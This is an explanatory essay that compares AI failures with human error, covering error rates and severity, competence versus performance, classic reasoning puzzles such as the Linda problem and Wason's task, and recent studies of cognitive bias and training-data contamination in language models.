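# Judging AI Failures Against Human Error: Biases, Scams, Cults and Safety-Critical Work

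## What it means to compare AI errors with human errors

AI systems make mistakes, and so do the people whose work they assist or take over. A language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, may invent a court case or get a simple sum wrong, while a person may misread a scan or wire savings to a swindler. Psychologists compare machine mistakes with human ones to find out whether a machine works anything like a mind. Engineers, regulators and employers compare them because they have to decide whether to use the machine for a particular job.

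The comparison also comes up in everyday conversation, when one person points to an AI failure and another replies that people make mistakes too. The reply is nearly always true, but it settles little on its own because people use it to support three largely unrelated conclusions. The first is that the failure does not show a lack of ability, since people who can do arithmetic still make arithmetic mistakes. The second is that the system is good enough to use. The third, and the strongest claim, is that the system needs no precautions beyond those already applied to human workers.

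### The missing premises

Robin Hill, in *Observation of Bias*, a post on the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, wrote the reply out as a formal argument about automated decisions on matters such as loans. AI systems show bias. People show bias. Therefore we should use AI systems. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, grants both premises and points out that the conclusion does not follow. It would begin to follow if AI systems reached fewer biased conclusions than people do, or if developers could rid the systems of bias by working on them for a while. She considered neither claim well supported. (Bias here means unfair treatment. The psychologists' term *cognitive bias* covers any systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm, such as logic or probability theory.)

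Hill then tries her own preferred conclusion on the same premises: AI systems show bias, people show bias, therefore we should use people. This argument also needs another premise, so she adds that AI systems do not recognise their own bias, while people sometimes recognise theirs. By people she means institutions and whole societies as well as individual clerks. Her example is the long struggle for civil rights in the United States. She admits this support is shaky, given how long people acted confidently on their biases. Another problem is that an institution that can investigate its clerks can also investigate its software, so a program's inability to detect its own bias matters much less when someone else is checking for it.

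The other uses of the reply also need further premises. To argue that a failure does not show inability, one needs some reason to think that something else caused it. With people we usually have that reason, because we have watched the same person succeed at similar tasks many times. To argue that a system is good enough to use, one needs to know how often and how badly it fails, and how the people who would otherwise do the work compare. To argue that no special precautions are necessary, one needs existing safeguards to catch the machine's errors about as well as they catch human ones. One of these premises can easily hold without the others. A pocket calculator is good enough for sums whether or not it understands arithmetic, and a surgeon who has been awake for thirty hours should not be operating, despite still having the ability.

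The reply that humans also make errors tends to fail in practice when it comes to safeguards. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views on AI, takes errors to be inevitable on both sides and asks which ones a defender can tolerate and how to control them. Suppose a system searches police video and misses the decisive moment. A person could check its work, but finding what it missed means watching all the footage, which may now come from twelve streams instead of a single dashboard camera, and then the system has saved no time. Accountability is a separate matter, since a program cannot answer for a mistake as a lawyer can.

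### Equal error rates, unequal damage

An *error rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, in a stated set of situations. Although it leaves out a lot, people look at this figure first when they compare a machine with a person.

Suppose two clerks, Ann and Ben, each process 1,000 invoices and get 10 wrong, an error rate of 1%. Each of Ann's mistakes is an overpayment of 20 dollars, so they cost 200 dollars in all. Nine of Ben's are the same, but in the tenth he pays 50,000 dollars to a company that does not exist. Averaged over all 1,000 invoices, Ann's errors cost 20 cents per invoice and Ben's cost a little over 50 dollars, about 250 times as much.

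Suppose Ann makes her mistakes on Friday afternoons, so a supervisor who rechecks Friday's work finds all of them, while Ben's turn up anywhere. They differ in *error profile*, meaning which cases a person or system gets wrong, as distinct from how many. Ben also has poor *worst-case reliability*, which is how rarely a system fails badly, including in rare or hostile situations. Suppose too that the expensive mistake happened because Ben skips his checks on anything marked "final notice". That is an *exploitable mistake*, one that somebody else can trigger on purpose and profit from. A fraudster who learns about it can send him fifty such invoices next month, and he will get every one wrong. His 1% error rate doesn't predict the resulting losses, because it was measured on last month's invoices.

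People can also design inputs that mislead AI systems, much as a "final notice" stamp misleads people. An *adversarial example* is an input altered or chosen to make a system err. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places where an AI system will read it, to make the system follow the attacker instead of its user.

Risk managers have long tried to get severity into the arithmetic. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the guidance on AI from the US standards institute, defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds rather than only producing text. Their safety score is

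$$\mathcal{R}_{Saf} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a violation is a breach of some rule the agent should keep, and severity counts 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. It is instructive to run the two clerks through this. If the small overpayments count as low and the 50,000 dollars as high, Ann scores 0.9975 and Ben 0.99675. A 250-fold difference in losses has shrunk to less than a thousandth of a point, because the scale allows the worst mistake to be only four times as bad as the mildest. Rabanser and colleagues are alert to the general danger: they keep safety out of their overall reliability average, on the ground that averaging would hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Ben's pattern is a realistic one for machines, too. *Reliability Engineering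 for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. In *safety-critical* work, where a failure can kill or seriously injure people, the occasional catastrophe is most of what matters.

Ann and Ben at least do the same job in the same workplace. Anyone making a real comparison first has to choose a *comparison class*, the group whose failures the AI's failures are compared with, such as all drivers or only sober ones, or specialists rather than doctors in general. They then need a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test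 and the AI test. Few people who say that humans make mistakes too could provide these details.

An imprecise baseline can make either people or AI look better than they are. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that engineers informally put human performance on a task at 95%, and doubts that this is realistic, partly because people are good at recovering from their own errors. If a person and a robot each get 5 steps in 100 wrong, and the person notices and fixes four errors while the robot notices none, the person leaves one error and the robot leaves five. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language systems had overtaken people and found the tests too flawed, often in the systems' favour, to show whether the claims were true.

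### What a failure shows about ability

Scott Alexander's 2025 comic dialogue *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts humans in the place of language models and has God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, repeat the arguments of AI's defenders and critics. God is promoting humans on a podcast, and Iblis thinks they are hype. Iblis shows one human who can solve a familiar kind of mathematics problem but not the same mathematics in an unfamiliar form, another who gets a puzzle about two things that each weigh a pound wrong, and a third who has a doctorate but cannot draw a decent map of Europe from memory. He concludes that humans match superficial patterns and understand nothing. God replies that the human had a working memory of about seven items and no scratchpad, that the question was ambiguous, or that the human was an obsolete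 version.

This is a reductio. If failing such tests proved a lack of understanding, humans would understand nothing. Humans do understand some things, so failing the tests doesn't prove a lack of understanding. That seems right, but the dialogue can establish little more. Iblis takes his examples from many different humans, so they don't show how often any one person fails. The argument also gives no evidence that something that fails the tests does understand. Iblis's good rejoinder, "You can come up with excuses and exceptions for each of these", applies equally to anyone who defends a language model, because an excuse that would fit every possible failure doesn't explain any of them.

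We can test an excuse for an error by removing the obstacle that supposedly caused it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes this method from psychology. *Competence* is what a mind or system is able to do, and *performance* is what it shows in a particular test. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows English grammar. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers tested them without requiring them to use their hands, they stared longer at an object that floated without support. This suggests that they had some knowledge of gravity that their clumsiness had hidden.

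Firestone, a psychologist, draws three conditions for a fair comparison out of experiments on image recognition:

- **Give the machine the human's limits.** Tiny alterations that people cannot see may change how a program labels a photograph. When researchers required the alterations to work through a model of the human retina, a cat altered to pass for a dog acquired visibly doglike features, and people who saw it briefly called it a dog as well.
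- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list and cannot answer "grey stripes". People who had to choose from similar labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise a cropped picture down to some critical size and then abruptly fail, whereas programs seemed to get worse gradually. The experimenters had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops that suited the programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

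A difference can also survive all this. Nine image-recognition networks did no better than chance, or barely better, at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem people needed about six examples, and the best network was still guessing after a million. None of the fairness conditions explains that away, so Firestone takes it for a real gap in competence. (It is a gap in those networks, which date from before 2020, and tells us little about current systems.)

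The method is for answering a psychologist's question. I would not want an engineer to use the answer unchanged, because a program that mislabels a road sign has still made an error, even if its fixed list of labels caused it.

 Injury and loss come from performance, whatever the competence behind it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and argue that researchers hold a double standard. Researchers readily suspect that a model got the right answer for the wrong reasons. They rarely consider that it got the wrong answer despite being competent, though they routinely make that allowance for people. One of their examples is a task that requires matching a verb to a distant subject in sentences with nested clauses. An early study found that people did better than models, but the people had received instructions,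 training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method merely because people use a different one. A general procedure for addition would count as competence even if no human used it, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it fails on new sums. They argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but should not be treated as a list of requirements. This is their answer to the objection that humans are the only available standard because they are the only undisputed example of thinking in language.

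People sometimes fall short of the standard themselves. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people samples from nine tests that developers use on AI, most of them about social or moral judgement. On average, the people matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one test, on judging whether a remark is supportive, they scored 45%, where guessing would give 50%. A model with the same scores would look mediocre. Not all of these mismatches are necessarily human error, because the answer key may be wrong on questions of humour or tact. Firestone borrows the term "anthropofabulation" for the broader habit of inflating human ability by picturing a skilled person on a good day.

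### Whether human safeguards fit machine mistakes

None of this helps the claim that AI needs no special precautions, and Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, attack that claim head on. They accept that people err constantly. Their point is that societies have spent centuries building checks around the particular ways in which people err. Casinos rotate their dealers, because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Such checks work because human mistakes cluster at the edges of what someone knows, rise and fall predictably with tiredness and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. (Ann's supervisor relies on the same regularity every Friday.)

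They argued that the language models of January 2025 offered none of these aids. Errors came at seemingly random times and on any topic. A model might be as likely to botch calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident either way. These mistakes differed from human ones more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses "non-human errors" in much the same sense, for failures that a person would rarely make.

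Schneier and Sanders concede that some model failures resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes answers in opinion polls, and some tricks that manipulate models, such as pretending to be someone else, have long worked on people. How closely model errors resemble human ones on reasoning puzzles is an empirical question. Weird errors are also not necessarily dangerous. Few people will act on advice to put glue on pizza, one of their examples, and a mistake that looks sensible may do more harm.

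Their essay argues from examples and describes the models available when it was written. Rabanser and colleagues have since measured some of the same properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Recent models are somewhat better at admitting ignorance, in that they are noticeably better calibrated: their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But a system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check. For that, its confidence must be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. By this measure, newer models generally did better on simulated customer service but showed no clear improvement on a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the most recent did worse.

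Predictability has improved less. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, but only 0.04 if the agent completes it three times out of five. Consistency remained low across all the models. If an agent fails the same 40% of tasks every time, its owner can at least learn not to give it those tasks.

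*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits model error into a consistent part (bias, in the statistical sense) and an inconsistent part (variance). In several models from 2025, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone designing checks, because combining several attempts at the same question reduces the inconsistent part, though it does not correct errors the model makes every time. Schneier and Sanders had already recommended this method for AI, noting that people would not put up with being asked the same question repeatedly.

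A checker can catch another's errors only if it errs on different cases. *Correlated errors* are those that several people or systems make on the same cases, so one does not catch the other's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with language models on questions from several areas of AI safety. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, which is close to a draw on error rates alone. Yet the two often failed on different questions, and on 12.7% of the items the people were right and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong. People were relatively strong on some subjects and the AI on others, which is slight evidence against the idea that machine errors are spread evenly across subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of error, people and models correlated at 0.41, and Sonnet and Google's Gemini at 0.60. Pairing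 a person with a model could therefore reach at most 78 to 79% accuracy, against at most 74.9% for the two models together, assuming a reviewer who always chooses the correct answer when either provides it.

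## Reasoning puzzles that people and language models get wrong

Schneier and Sanders called the mistakes of language models weird. Reasoning puzzles are one way to test this claim, because psychologists have spent some sixty years collecting short problems that many educated adults get wrong, mostly in the same way. A model can give the correct answer, the common wrong answer, or a wrong answer that people rarely give.

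These results are hard to interpret. Rewording a puzzle can cut the share of people who get it wrong from nearly all to almost none, and psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether some of the answers counted as errors are wrong. The puzzles and their solutions are also common in the text models are trained on.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to students as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% chose the second option.

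The norm here is the conjunction rule of probability theory:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B).$$

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose a city has 1,000 female bank tellers, 200 of them feminists. Linda's description fits 2,000 women in the city, including 20 of the feminist tellers and 8 of the other tellers. A woman who fits it then has a 1.4% chance of being a bank teller (28 in 2,000) and a 1% chance of being a feminist bank teller (20 in 2,000). No other numbers could reverse that order, because every feminist teller who fits the description is also counted as a teller who fits it. The wrong answer is appealing because the description fits feminist tellers much better than tellers in general, matching 10% of the former and only 2.8% of the latter.

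Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how probable a statement about Linda is by how well it fits her description, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. When they asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% ranked the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. Across all the statements about Linda, the average rankings for probability and resemblance had a correlation of 0.98.

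Training in statistics made little difference when the two critical statements appeared in a list of eight. The error rate was 89% among students who had never studied statistics, 90% among graduate students who had, and 85% among doctoral students in decision science. Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make it obvious that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When they reworded the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win 10 dollars, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. The error rate fell furthest, to 36%, when graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated only the two statements side by side.

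Knowing the subject matter didn't help either. In the same work, 103 hospital physicians ranked, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung or a similar condition might have. On average, 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one (partial paralysis and shortness of breath, say) above the unlikely symptom alone. Of 62 physicians who answered a question about how they had read the symptoms, 60 said they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean "partial paralysis and nothing else", a reading that would have excused their ranking.

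### Cards, syllogisms and anchors

The English psychologist Peter Wason devised his card selection task in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The correct answer follows from elementary logic. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so you need the E, which might have an odd number on its back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. When Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled the results of several experiments in 1970, only 5 of 128 people had chosen the E and the 7. Another 59 had chosen the E and the 4, and 42 had chosen the E alone.

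Experimenters have repeated that result many times with letters and numbers, but it can disappear when the rule is about something else. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, with cards for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as in the original task. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice on the original task is sensible if people think they are gathering evidence about a rule in the world at large. Someone who wonders whether all ravens are black does well to look at ravens, and may learn something from looking at black things, but there are far too many things that aren't black to inspect them all.

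Belief bias concerns syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not anyone believes the conclusion. For example, this syllogism is invalid: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and the conclusion would then be false. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported in 1983 that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one, and 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions. People accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones.

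Later experiments have reproduced this pattern, but its interpretation has changed somewhat. In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid, but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

Tversky and Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked participants what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. The wheel has no bearing on the question, so the two groups should agree. Anchoring is usually measured by dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors, which here gives 20/55, or about 0.36. The effect has survived replication better than most findings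 in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated a set of well-known experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, found strong effects on all four of its anchoring questions. These experiments measure the size of the effect but don't give an error rate, because an estimate of 45% doesn't by itself show that the person who made it was anchored.

### What the errors prove

Most of the students without statistical training accepted the conjunction rule when somebody put it to them, and did not defend their answers about Linda. They had not treated the rule as settling the matter. One said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman judged the students fairly severely, comparing them to young children who half know that pouring water into another glass leaves its quantity unchanged, but still insist that the tall glass holds more.

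The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in 1981 that no experiment of this kind could show people to be irrational. In his view, philosophers and mathematicians don't discover the norms of reasoning in nature but work them out by putting into order the judgements that ordinary people make about particular cases when they think carefully. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to rely on the same judgements, so the ability cannot conflict with the norms. Cohen concluded that the apparent errors in the experiments must have another explanation. A misleading question might have caused a slip, much as an optical illusion does, people might not have learned the mathematics they needed, or the experimenter might have applied the wrong norm.

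Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already challenged the first step of Cohen's argument, that norms of reasoning merely organize people's careful judgements. Some people keep believing that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after a run of reds, however long they think about it. If Cohen's first step were right, that would be sound reasoning for them. His argument also allows for many errors in practice, because a physician's wrong ranking of symptoms is still wrong even if it is only a performance slip.

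Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intuition". *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982) separates judgements that people reach informally, without analysis, from rules that fit their everyday picture of the world. The conjunction rule seems to be intuitive in the second sense, since people readily accept it, but to play little part in their informal judgements. Cohen was interested in which rules people accept, while Tversky and Kahneman were interested in how people judge when nobody reminds them of those rules.

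*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) raised a more practical objection, that in everyday language "probable" can also mean plausible, credible or conceivable. Listeners expect speakers to tell them relevant things, but if "probable" has its mathematical sense, Linda's life story is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. So a cooperative listener may well conclude that the experimenter is asking which description makes the more plausible story. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich do the problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person with poor German. Fifteen violated the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the 39 explanations the 18 students gave were mathematical.

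In another experiment, some students rated how typical Linda was of each group before they were asked about probability, so the life story had already served a purpose. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

Gigerenzer's best-known remedy is to ask about frequencies. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists, none of their 20 participants violated the rule. In earlier results they collected, the median violation rate was 87% when people ranked probabilities (17 conditions in 10 studies) and 17% when they estimated frequencies. The 17% is the median of only five results, which range from 0% to 85%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also attributed about 30 of the 70 percentage points between the medians to people making fewer of these errors when they estimate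 numbers than when they rank.

The ambiguity of the word "probable" cannot fully explain the error. Tversky and Kahneman left the word out of a question about a 10-dollar bet, and 56% of people still chose the worse bet. They had also asked 93 people about the tennis champion Björn Borg, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. When 56 other students sorted possible match results under these headings, almost all of them interpreted the headings in their strict logical sense.

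Hertwig and Kahneman eventually ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested Hertwig's suspicion that people take "bank tellers and feminists" to cover anyone who is either, as they do with "friends and colleagues". The wording "bank tellers and are feminists" should prevent that reading. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit one phrase or another. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people online. The table gives the average estimates.

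| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one unrelated item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no unrelated items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five unrelated items, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no unrelated items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig could point to the second row, where his wording made the effect disappear, and Kahneman to the first and third. They did not reach agreement. The larger replication, which like the second row used no unrelated items, supported Kahneman because people gave higher numbers for either version of the conjunction. But the effect does not occur with every such description. For a second character in the same replication, a rebellious artistic type called James, people gave slightly lower numbers for "Republicans and artists" than for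 "Republicans".

These experiments also do not yield an error rate. Each person made only one estimate about Linda, so no individual contradicted themselves and the inconsistency appears only in the group averages.

These results bear on the reply that people make mistakes too. A language model that gets half of a set of Linda-type problems wrong does much better than people asked to rank probabilities, 87% of whom err, but its error rate is about three times the 17% for people asked to estimate frequencies. If Gigerenzer is right about the meaning of "probable", many of the people in the 87% made no mistake. Some statisticians would go further, since they hold that probability theory applies only to repeated events and sets no standard for a question about one woman.

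### Human errors in earlier models

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same reasoning problems, including syllogisms and Wason's card task, in a study first circulated in 2022 and published in final form in 2024. Both people and models were more accurate when an argument's content matched the facts, and this effect was clear in the syllogisms. People and models were less alike on Wason's task, where the larger models did much better than people and tended to choose different cards when they went wrong. The models tested, such as Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

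*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) describes other studies from those years, whose findings differ. One group found that GPT-3.5 showed anchoring and several other human biases. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found in 2024 that models were often irrational, but mostly in ways that people are not. A model might reason correctly and then state the wrong answer, or make an arithmetic mistake. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested a series of OpenAI models, from the earliest to GPT-4, and found that human-like errors appeared as the models grew and then disappeared, with GPT-4 getting over 90% right.

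That last result helps explain the others, because whether researchers find that models err like people could depend on the year they test them. When Avena and colleagues gave the classic tests to models on sale in 2026, the models no longer gave the old biased answers.

### Bias tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) sort every answer into the same three kinds: rational, human-like, or neither. They tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all from 2023 and 2024, on questions from classic experiments. Ten of the questions concern beliefs and have right answers given by probability theory. Bigger and newer models answered these more rationally. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got 2 of the 10 right, the small version of its successor got 5, and the large version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got all 10.

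Six further questions concern preferences, and on these the trend reversed. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of them, and the later Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, you receive 1,000 dollars and then choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Most people take the certain 500. In a second version, you receive 2,000 dollars and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most people gamble. Both versions offer the same choice, between ending up with 1,500 dollars for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, allows any attitude to risk, but not one that changes when the same outcomes are described as losses.

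Bini and colleagues guess that training models on people's ratings of answers causes this human-like drift, and that larger amounts of training data help models find the correct statistics. They did not test either guess. Telling a model to think as a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational.

Their most useful experiment for present purposes may be one that has no published answer. The models saw 40 values of a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. The series followed

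$$x_t = \mu + \rho\, x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t,$$

where $\rho$ is how far each value carries over into the next and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and the latest value is 10 above the long-run average, the best forecast is 5 above it. People tend to forecast something higher, as though $\rho$ were 0.8. So did GPT-4o and the small versions of Claude and Gemini, while larger models came close to the true value. A model cannot have memorised the right response to a fresh series of random numbers, so this is better evidence of a human-like tendency than another go at Linda would be.

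*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey. It tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring, framing and representativeness, and collected nearly 2.9 million answers. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and some early reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios with blanks for jobs, objects and numbers, and a program filled in the blanks 25 different ways, so that a model was less likely to have seen the exact question before. On average, 17.8% to 57.3% of answers were biased. Larger models generally did better. More detail in the question reduced most biases, but made models more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to character instead of circumstances.

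A guess that researchers label biased can be the one probability theory recommends. To illustrate representativeness, Knipper and colleagues describe an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt. They write that anyone who guesses the smartly dressed one is the therapist is biased, because either person is equally likely to be the therapist. That was true before anyone saw the clothes, but clothes can change the odds. If half of electricians wear overalls to work and one therapist in a hundred does, the overalls are strong evidence that the person wearing them is the electrician.

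Another of their illustrations offers a certain 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the certain 100 as a bias. Under expected utility theory, however, taking the 100 can be rational. For someone who owns 60 coins and values every doubling of wealth equally, the certain gain has a value of $\ln 160 \approx 5.08$, which is higher than the gamble's $0.8 \ln 260 + 0.2 \ln 10 \approx 4.91$. The two choices in Kahneman and Tversky's problem above are a better test of bias, because no attitude to risk makes them consistent. If many of the 220 scenarios resemble these illustrations, some of the bias reported in the survey is rational behavior. The survey also has no human comparison group, so its figures don't show whether a model is more or less biased than a person.

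Testing the same question with and without the misleading element avoids part of this difficulty, as the 1974 experiment did by using two positions on the rigged wheel. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. Anchors, sunk costs and similar lures moved the models' judgements by an average of only 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. The order of the options mattered far more. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they compared two items, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which item came first.

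People are sensitive to order too, for example in surveys, but Huang and colleagues attribute the models' preference for the first option to how developers train them, not to human habits in the training text. The preference also responds to a different remedy. A warning that order means nothing reduced it sharply, whereas warnings about misleading shortcuts in judgement lowered the models' accuracy on these questions by about 4 points.

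### Puzzles the models have already read

Hertwig and Gigerenzer recruited only people who had never come across the Linda problem. No one can do the same with language models, because discussions of Linda, Wason's cards and the rigged wheel fill textbooks, blogs and lecture notes, and developers train models on a large share of that text. Because of this overlap, which researchers call contamination, a model that answers "bank teller" may have applied the conjunction rule or may have recognised the problem from its training data.

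Avena and colleagues tested the most recent models in any of these studies: ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and models from five other companies, each with its reasoning mode on and off. They wrote or adapted 20 probability problems whose obvious answer is wrong, and took 50 ordinary exercises from an Italian university textbook. Each model tried each problem four times. The average score was 0.96 on the ordinary exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning on did best, scoring 0.84. Turning reasoning on generally raised scores a good deal on the counterintuitive problems and hardly changed them on the ordinary ones.

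They also took famous paradoxes and retold each as a different story with the same mathematics. Nearly every model solved nearly every original, but scores fell by more than 20% on average on the retold versions. The stronger models sometimes recognized and named the original puzzle, so the true effect of memory may be larger. But a retold puzzle can also be harder to follow, and people might do worse on it too.

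The most telling example is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and an animal is behind each of the others. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with an animal behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, because your first choice is wrong two times out of three, and in those cases the host has removed the other wrong door. Most people think switching makes no difference.

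In the new version the prizes are a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep that belongs to a billionaire, who will pay handsomely for its return. You want that sheep. The host knows which doors hide sheep but cannot tell the two sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors at random from those with a sheep behind them, and you see the ordinary one. In 600 games, your first door will hide each of the three prizes about 200 times:

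- If you chose the billionaire's sheep, the host can only show you the ordinary one, and he does so in all 200 games.
- If you chose the ordinary sheep, the only sheep he can show you is the billionaire's, so none of these games match the story.
- If you chose the car, he picks between the two sheep at random and shows you the ordinary one in about 100 games.

That leaves 300 games that match the story, and in 200 of them you already have the sheep you want, so staying is the better choice. Several models answered "switch", which is the well-known answer to the original Monty Hall problem.

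The models' mistake differs from the one people make on the original Monty Hall problem, where they see no reason to switch. Somebody who had never heard of the problem would probably say that switching makes no difference here either, which is wrong in a different way from the models' answer. But somebody who half remembered the answer to the original might say "switch" straight away. Avena and colleagues didn't test their problems on people, so nobody knows how often people would make the models' mistake, and there is no human score to compare with 0.59. An ordinary adult might score much lower, since the 20 problems were chosen because human intuition does badly on them.

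A result from Avena and colleagues matters for anyone who plans to have models check each other. They added a user's opinion to each problem, always in favour of a wrong answer. A wrong answer alone lowered scores by 11%, and one backed by a fallacious argument the researchers had written lowered them by 7%. When the argument came from another model's own failed attempt at the same problem, scores fell by 34%, enough to take a model from 0.60 to about 0.40. Reasoning mode gave no clear protection.

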